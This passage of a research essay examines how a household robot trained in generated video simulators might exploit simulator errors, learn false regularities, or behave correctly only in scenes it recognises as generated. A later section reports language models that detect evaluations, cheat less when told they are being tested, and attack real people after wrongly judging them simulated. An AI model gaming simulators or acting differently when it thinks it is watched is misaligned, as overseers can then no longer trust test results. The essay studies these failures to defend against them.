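A generator trained on data similar to the robot's would probably be least reliable in the scenes developers need most, which are those that expose a proxy goal. Such scenes are rare in the robot's training data, so the generator would have seen few of them too.

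*TailOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence of such errors. The study asked image and video models to show people using tools in 80 tasks, each in three versions. For example, a person might hammer in a nail with a hammer, with a heavy book, or with something that could not work. The video model Sora 2 got 63% of the interaction right with ordinary tools, 40% with unusual ones and 36% with impossible ones. People's ratings were higher but fell in the same way. Telling the video models what should happen hardly helped, since they often reverted to familiar outcomes, such as showing a carrot being cut even when the tool was a sponge. A model trained mostly on scenes of people clearing everything off tables might likewise show the cup being cleared, whatever the prompt says.

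*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version of the simulation lemma, in which the error has one term for the model's inaccuracy on its training data and another for how far the policy under test departs from the policy that collected the data. The second term will be large for a robot with an unusual goal. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) found this problem in practice with world models trained on expert demonstrations. They did worse on other movements, and sometimes showed the robot doing something different from what it had been told to do.

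The generator may even have the same problem as the robot. *World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that several models of how the world works can fit the same observations perfectly but make different predictions about what would have happened under other circumstances. In recordings of skilled robots, fruit rises whenever the gripper does. These recordings fit both "fruit rises if the gripper is holding it" and "fruit rises with the gripper", and only a missed grasp would show which rule is right.

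But a scene that is rare in the robot's training data isn't necessarily rare in the generator's. The household robot's training included no half-full cups, but a generator trained on a vast range of videos has probably had thousands in its data. That data includes far fewer examples of robots pouring away a drink that somebody wanted, so it makes sense to treat scenes and actions separately. Developers can often get the scene right by supplying a photograph as the first frame. The argument is much stronger for the consequences of unusual actions, and a comparison of two goals always includes the action that a sensible demonstrator would have avoided.

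A world model can also be capable of generating a rare event but seldom produce it in random samples. *StressDream* steered a model towards five rare driving events, including a collision. Twenty steps of steering gave better matches than the best of 40 random samples, according to a judge model. This is evidence that search can partly make up for the rarity, but a video that matches the request can still get the physics of the collision wrong.

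### Getting the decisive facts right

The simplest remedy is to keep scenes short, which the table of required gaps and the WorldOracle results both support. Developers can even stop the scene at the moment of choice, when the gripper closes on the cup. The person who labels it knows what happens to tea in a sink, so the simulation doesn't have to show it. Short scenes don't work for goals that lead to different behavior only over time. Shah and colleagues' agent, for example, showed its shield-collecting habit only in longer runs. Short scenes also don't remove a model's bias toward predicting success. When Xu and colleagues had the Ctrl-World model predict just 16 frames, 27 of 30 failing sequences looked more like the real success than the real failure.

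A second model could check each scene. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tested eight video models on 40 controlled tasks and found that explicit measurements of the videos agreed with people's judgments better than a vision-language model's scores did. A checker should therefore measure the level of the tea instead of rating how realistic the video is. If it rejected nine out of ten empty cups and accepted nine out of ten half-full ones, the share of empty cups would fall from 20% to under 3%, and "remove" would be worth 13 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Such a checker is useful for facts that the prompt specifies, but it can't determine whether a real cup would have tipped over, because it has only the video.

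Explicit simulators such as Marble, from World Labs, solve a different part of the problem by turning text or images into a 3D scene that stays the same when the robot looks away. Hu and colleagues note that such systems concentrate on reconstructing and exploring a scene and don't model the effects of actions. Someone still has to add a physics engine, which can also be wrong. Hu and colleagues describe the liquid in their own Unity scene as stylised.

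A hybrid design seems the most promising for this purpose, because the difference between two goals usually depends on only a few facts. A program could store how much tea is in the cup and where its owner is, and update both by fixed rules, while a video model draws the kitchen. If the tea disappeared from the video, it would still be in the program's record, and a checker could compare the two. But a programmer has to know in advance which facts to store. If nobody has thought of the proxy goal, the fact that distinguishes it from the intended goal may be left to the video model.

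Graphics programs can also help train video models. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the 3D program Blender to produce 1.5 million examples that teach models that objects are solid and persist when hidden. Their fine-tuned model scored best in its category on their own test.

Reconstruction starts from a real place instead of a prompt. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (World Labs, 2026) describes recording a real task, rebuilding it as a simulation and then varying the objects, clutter, physics and camera position. World Labs reports that its simulations predict which policies will do better on real robots and where they will fail. The company is describing its own product, though, and ranking policies is easier than getting a single scene right. It also says that the shape, weight and friction of real objects may be uncertain. Developers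 could run a scene with several plausible values for these properties and keep it only if the same action is best each time.

The most convincing check is to stage some of the scenes for real. If the real and simulated outcomes agree in 30 out of 30 scenes, developers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 10%. According to the earlier table, an error rate of 10% would still be too high to take single answers at face value. The 30 scenes must be a random sample of those the search selected, because a simulator that does well on ordinary scenes may do badly on ones picked for being unusual. Developers can sometimes stage dangerous scenes with harmless substitutes, such as sweets in a medicine bottle.

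Real outcomes can also improve the simulator. Xu and colleagues ran altered sequences to check their outcomes, then fine-tuned their models on them. On the tasks that supplied the new examples, the average difference in value between successful and failing sequences was 0.282, compared with 0.003 after ordinary fine-tuning. The examples worked because they showed different actions from the same starting point. Training on the same number of ordinary failures produced a difference of 0.014, compared with 0.124 for the altered sequences. On a real arm that moved a cup, the share of failures that the model predicted as successes fell from 90% to 33%. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training on alternative actions, which reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

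The repair was only partial. Xu and colleagues' model now wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful sequences, up from 31%, and it still couldn't tell success from failure on a set of longer tasks. It had almost never been too optimistic on those tasks, because it gave nearly every sequence a low value. Developers testing a simulator should therefore run both the action that suits the intended goal and the one that suits the proxy for real, and check that the simulator correctly predicts the difference between their outcomes.

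## Learning the simulator's quirks instead of the goal

Training makes simulation errors more dangerous because a learning algorithm reinforces whatever behavior earns reward, even if the reward comes from an error. A simulator quirk is a pattern in the generated world that doesn't exist in the real one and that an agent can learn to rely on. The table shows three ways quirks could mislead the household robot.

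| Failure | In the generated kitchen | In a real kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting an error | The robot pushes a half-full cup halfway over the table's edge to wipe underneath. The cup stays there, and the robot earns full reward. | The cup falls. |
| Relying on a false regularity | Every drink that somebody still wants is steaming, so the robot learns to spare steaming cups. | The robot pours away somebody's iced tea. |
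| Learning the goal only for generated scenes | The robot throws away rubbish and spares drinks. | The robot empties the table, as it did before the extra training. |

A careful viewer might notice that the cup on the edge should have fallen. The iced tea and the emptied table are harder to foresee, because the robot does the right thing in every generated scene. The emptied table is the worst result for the proposal, because training meant to remove a proxy goal would have created a new one, "throw away rubbish in scenes that look generated, and empty the table everywhere else".

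### Monsters that stopped firing

A well-known case of exploitation comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models*. They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a world model to predict what happens next and whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller entirely inside that model.

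In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that, in some runs, stopped the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could put it out by moving a certain way. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a controller usually reaches states that are unlike those in the recordings and that the model predicts wrongly. Their controller could also access the model's internal memory, which is like letting a player see inside the game engine. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) remarks that an agent in a world model optimises against the quirks of a neural network.

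Ha and Schmidhuber made exploitation harder by adding randomness. Their model gives a probability distribution over what happens next, and a temperature setting controls how random its samples are. The table shows average scores.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
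| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play, for comparison | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller was almost perfect in the learned game and slightly worse than random play in the real one. At 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it didn't need an exploit and never had to learn to dodge. At 1.15, it did better in the real game than in the learned one, although its scores varied widely between games. At 1.30, the learned game was too hard for the controller to learn as much from it.

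A developer who relied on scores from the learned game would have chosen a temperature of 0.10, the worst setting in the real game. Finding the best setting, 1.15, required testing in the real game. Randomness is also less suitable for kitchen scenes than for the fireball game, because a higher temperature might make the generator empty more cups by accident, which would make the labels less reliable.

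### Why exploits are hard to rule out

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of the problem. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π in reality and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies for which

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

This means the simulator ranks the two policies in the wrong order. The paper proves that any simulator must reverse some pair of policies unless it ranks every policy exactly as reality does, or all policies have the same return in either the simulator or reality. The proof assumes that the set of policies includes all those whose choices can depend on the time step. Outside those two exceptions, a simulator that wrongly gives a good policy and a bad one the same score will also rank some other pair in the wrong order.

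The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a pair, or that the reversal will be large enough to matter. The paper also uses Lobel and Parr's bound on simulation error to derive a "safe horizon" within which the simulator is guaranteed not to be exploitable, under a relaxed definition with a tolerance ε. The safe horizon is another reason to keep scenes short.

### Robots trained in learned simulators

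Recent work with real robots shows that exploitation is still a problem, though developers can often manage it. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained policies from scratch inside learned world models, then ran them on three robots without further training. A robot arm pushed a T-shaped block into position, a four-legged robot pushed a cube into a football goal, and a humanoid lifted a box by its handle.

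For the four-legged robot and the humanoid, the researchers looked for errors in the world models before relying on them. People explored the models with virtual reality headsets to find badly simulated regions. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to find policies that earned artificially high returns by exploiting errors. They ran these policies on the real robot, recorded what happened, and trained the model on the recordings. They did this seven times for the humanoid, which supplied 4.4 of its 20.9 hours of data.

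*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes a similar method, World-VLA-Loop, which adds the updated policy's rollouts to the world model's training data. Such repairs make sense for lifting boxes, but they partly defeat the purpose of simulating dangerous scenes, because someone has to run the badly behaved policy outside the simulator. If the exploit involves heart medication, for example, the policy has to be run near real pills, or at least a harmless substitute.

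Policies that exploit a simulator sometimes still work in reality. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes several comparison runs in which robot policies partly collapsed into actions that earned high reward in the world model but were poor or nonsensical in reality. These policies often transferred well to the real robot anyway. The paper still recommends using real trials to decide when to stop training early, or keeping the new policy close to the original one.

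Using real evidence to decide when to stop training early makes sense here too. Staying close to the original policy is riskier when the aim is to correct a goal. A robot that starts with the goal "empty the table" has to change what it does with cups, and a penalty for departing from its old behaviour would discourage that change.

### Quirks that cost nothing in simulation

A robot can rely on a false regularity without ever earning undeserved reward. The prompt suggested earlier for the kitchen scene asks for a mug of steaming tea. If developers used that prompt for every scene, "spare steaming drinks" would fit the training as well as "spare drinks that somebody wants". Even with no error by the generator, the developers would have repeated the mistake of always putting the cheese in the corner.

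Güzel and colleagues guarded against one such regularity when they trained agents inside learned video games. If every imagined run lasts 15 steps, an agent can come to depend on that limit, for example by ignoring anything it can't reach in time. They varied the length between 5 and 22 steps. In the real maze game, agents trained with random lengths averaged a return of 4.62, compared with 3.92 for agents trained with a fixed length. But some of the random runs were longer than the fixed ones, which may have taught the agents more about distant rewards, so removing the fixed limit might explain only part of the gain.

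Developers can vary any feature they think of, such as the drink's temperature, the scene's length or the camera's height, but they are less likely to think of a slight softness around the edges of generated cups.

### When only the difficult scenes are generated

Suppose developers have 10,000 recordings of real tables with only rubbish on them. They add 500 generated scenes with a half-full cup, but they don't generate any ordinary tables because they already have plenty of real ones. This follows the proposal, but the right action is now to clear everything in every real scene and to leave the cup in every generated one. The robot can therefore earn full reward by recognising which scenes look generated, without considering whether anybody wants the tea.

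A robot that does consider this might do so only in generated scenes. Both of these goals fit all 10,500 examples:

- Throw away rubbish.
- Throw away rubbish in scenes that look generated, and empty the table everywhere else.

The two goals conflict only in a real kitchen with something worth keeping on the table, and the training set still has no scene like that. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, the 500 generated scenes are distinguishing if the proxy goal is "empty the table", but non-distinguishing if it is the conditional goal. The new scenes have ruled out the old proxy goal without making the robot any safer in a real kitchen.

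Training somewhat discourages the conditional goal if the robot can't always tell which scenes are generated. If it recognises 99% of the 500 generated scenes, it pours away the tea in the other 5. If the loss is 2.94 for each mistake, as in the earlier example, the average loss is only 0.0014 per training scene, which may be too little to change the policy. If the video were so realistic that the robot could only guess, it would pour away the tea in about 250 scenes, and the average loss would be 50 times as large.

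Better video should therefore help, but the cue doesn't have to be a visual flaw. Even if every frame looked perfect, the robot could recognise generated scenes if they all lasted ten seconds or all had a woman standing on the doorstep.

It isn't obvious which goal the robot would learn. The intended goal is simpler, since it applies the same rule in every kitchen. But the robot starts out emptying tables, and learning an exception for generated scenes might be a smaller change than giving up the old goal. Brown and Young's agents partly kept their preferences from an earlier stage of training, which is some reason to take this possibility seriously.

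The maze game would allow an easy experiment. Researchers could train a mouse on grey mazes with the cheese in the corner and blue mazes with the cheese elsewhere, then test it in new mazes of both colours with the cheese away from the corner. If it found the cheese in the blue mazes but ran to the corner in the grey ones, it would have learned the conditional goal. They could repeat this with fainter shades of blue to find out how noticeable the cue has to be for the mouse to learn that goal.

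### Language models that suspect a test

Current language models often look for signs that a situation is artificial. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). This suggests that training could make a model's behaviour depend on whether a situation seems artificial. It doesn't show that training has done so, or that the model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

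cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, draws the same distinction between recognising a test and acting differently because of it. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to review audit transcripts. In 43% of them, it found evidence linking Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a specific choice. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

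One small experiment did find a large change in one model. peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a shortcut from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative. They show that a cue can strongly affect whether a model cheats, but they don't identify which part of its training caused this.

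Models also mistake reality for simulation. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. A system that follows different rules in simulated and real situations may therefore apply the wrong one, even when developers know both rules.

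### Matched pairs and real scenes

Developers can weaken the link between a scene's look and its label by generating scenes in matched pairs. For example, two scenes could show the same generated kitchen, with the same soft edges and flickering light, but with a half-full cup in one and an empty cup in the other. The robot should leave the half-full cup and throw away the empty one. Because the artefacts are the same in both scenes, the robot can't use them to work out which action is right.

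A developer could make a pair by editing one detail of the first frame and running the generator from both versions with the same settings. A checker should then confirm that nothing else relevant has changed, since a video model might, for example, make the empty cup shinier.

But matched pairs don't rule out every wrong goal. The table shows which of three wrong rules still fit after developers add different scenes to the original 10,500.

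| Added scenes | "Clear everything except cups" | "Spare cups in generated scenes, and empty the table elsewhere" | "Throw away only rubbish in generated scenes, and empty the table elsewhere" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Generated tables with an empty cup | Ruled out | Ruled out | Fits |
| Real tables with a half-full cup | Fits | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Both | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

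The rule in the last column handles every generated scene correctly, so no number of generated pairs can expose it as long as the robot can tell they are generated. Real tables with a half-full cup can expose it, but a robot trained only on those could still learn never to touch cups, so developers need both kinds of scene.

A few real scenes could have a large effect. In the earlier example, a robot with the conditional goal poured away the tea in 5 of the 500 generated scenes. If developers added 50 real scenes of a table with a half-full cup, it would make about 50 more mistakes. Distinguishing scenes would still make up less than 0.5% of the training set, whereas agents trained on random levels in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes needed roughly 1% to 10% of levels to be distinguishing. Developers could replay the real scenes more often, as a regret-based search would do automatically,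 but the robot might then memorise them.

If developers had to stage every conflict for real, they would hardly need a generator. They might instead stage a few harmless conflicts and hope that these teach the robot to ignore the generated look in general. To check this, they could train it on real scenes for cups, unopened letters and reading glasses, and on generated scenes for medication. If the robot then spared a real medicine bottle filled with sweets, that would be good evidence that it had learned to ignore the generated look for medication too.

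Developers could also make real images look more like generated ones by passing every camera image through the generator's encoder and decoder, both in training and when the robot is in use. Real and generated images would then have similar textures. This would not remove cues in how objects move, and it might blur the level of the tea.

### Penalties and several generators

Another remedy uses an ensemble, meaning several world models that developers train separately. If the models disagree about what an action will do, the robot loses some reward for taking it:

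adjusted reward = reward − κ × disagreement

The number κ sets the strength of the penalty. If some models predict that the cup will stay on the table's edge and others predict that it will fall, the robot has less reason to put it there. But models that learned from similar recordings can share an error. The models in an ensemble trained mostly on successful grasps might all predict that the gripper is holding a piece of fruit that it missed, a false success like the one Duan and colleagues describe. Ha and Schmidhuber note that models with uncertainty estimates help somewhat but don't fully solve the problem.

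The penalty for disagreement between world models could also favour the proxy goal. Suppose leaving the cup is worth 0 and removing it, which means pouring away the tea, is worth −2.94. If the world models learned mostly from people clearing tables, they may agree about what happens when the robot removes the cup and disagree about what happens when it doesn't. With a penalty of 1 for removing the cup and 4 for leaving it, the totals would be −3.94 and −4, so the robot would do slightly better by pouring away the tea. Using disagreement to discard whole scenes before anyone labels them seems safer than using it to penalise individual actions.

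*HaWMPO* (2026) tests a related idea, penalising severely hallucinated parts of a generated rollout so that they influence the policy less. It reports more stable training and better robot performance, which is encouraging for reducing exploitation of the simulator's errors. The penalty would do little about the conditional goal, because a robot can recognise a generated scene even when it contains no errors.

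Using several generators should also make exploits less rewarding. A cup that balances on the edge in one simulated kitchen may fall in another, just as a trick for stopping fireballs became less reliable at a higher temperature. False regularities should also become less useful to learn, such as steam that one generator draws over every drink. But generators trained on similar videos will probably share some errors. The robot could also learn what all the generators have in common, or learn to recognise images from its own camera and treat everything else as generated.

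### A test outside the training generator

Before using the robot, developers could test it in a generator that it hasn't trained in. If it performs much worse there, it may have been relying on quirks of the first generator, though the second generator could also be at fault. This is a stricter test than the one for SIMA 2, where the SIMA Team used Genie 3 for both training and test scenes. But a robot with the conditional goal could still pass, because the second generator's scenes might also look generated to it.

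A real kitchen is the only place to test for that goal directly. The test can be short because a robot with that goal would fail most of the time. If it poured away the tea in 90% of real scenes, the chance of seeing it do so at least once in three scenes would be 99.9%, assuming independent results. A rarer fault would take many more scenes to find, and passing the test with cups would be only weak evidence about how the robot would handle medication.

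Developers also need to run the final test in real kitchens that they haven't used for any earlier decision. If they use real trials to choose a setting such as the temperature or, as *PlayWorld* recommends, to decide when to stop training, the policy they select may have done well in those trials partly by luck. The test kitchens should also look like ordinary homes, because a robot that has seen half-full cups only on a brightly lit laboratory table could learn to spare drinks only there.
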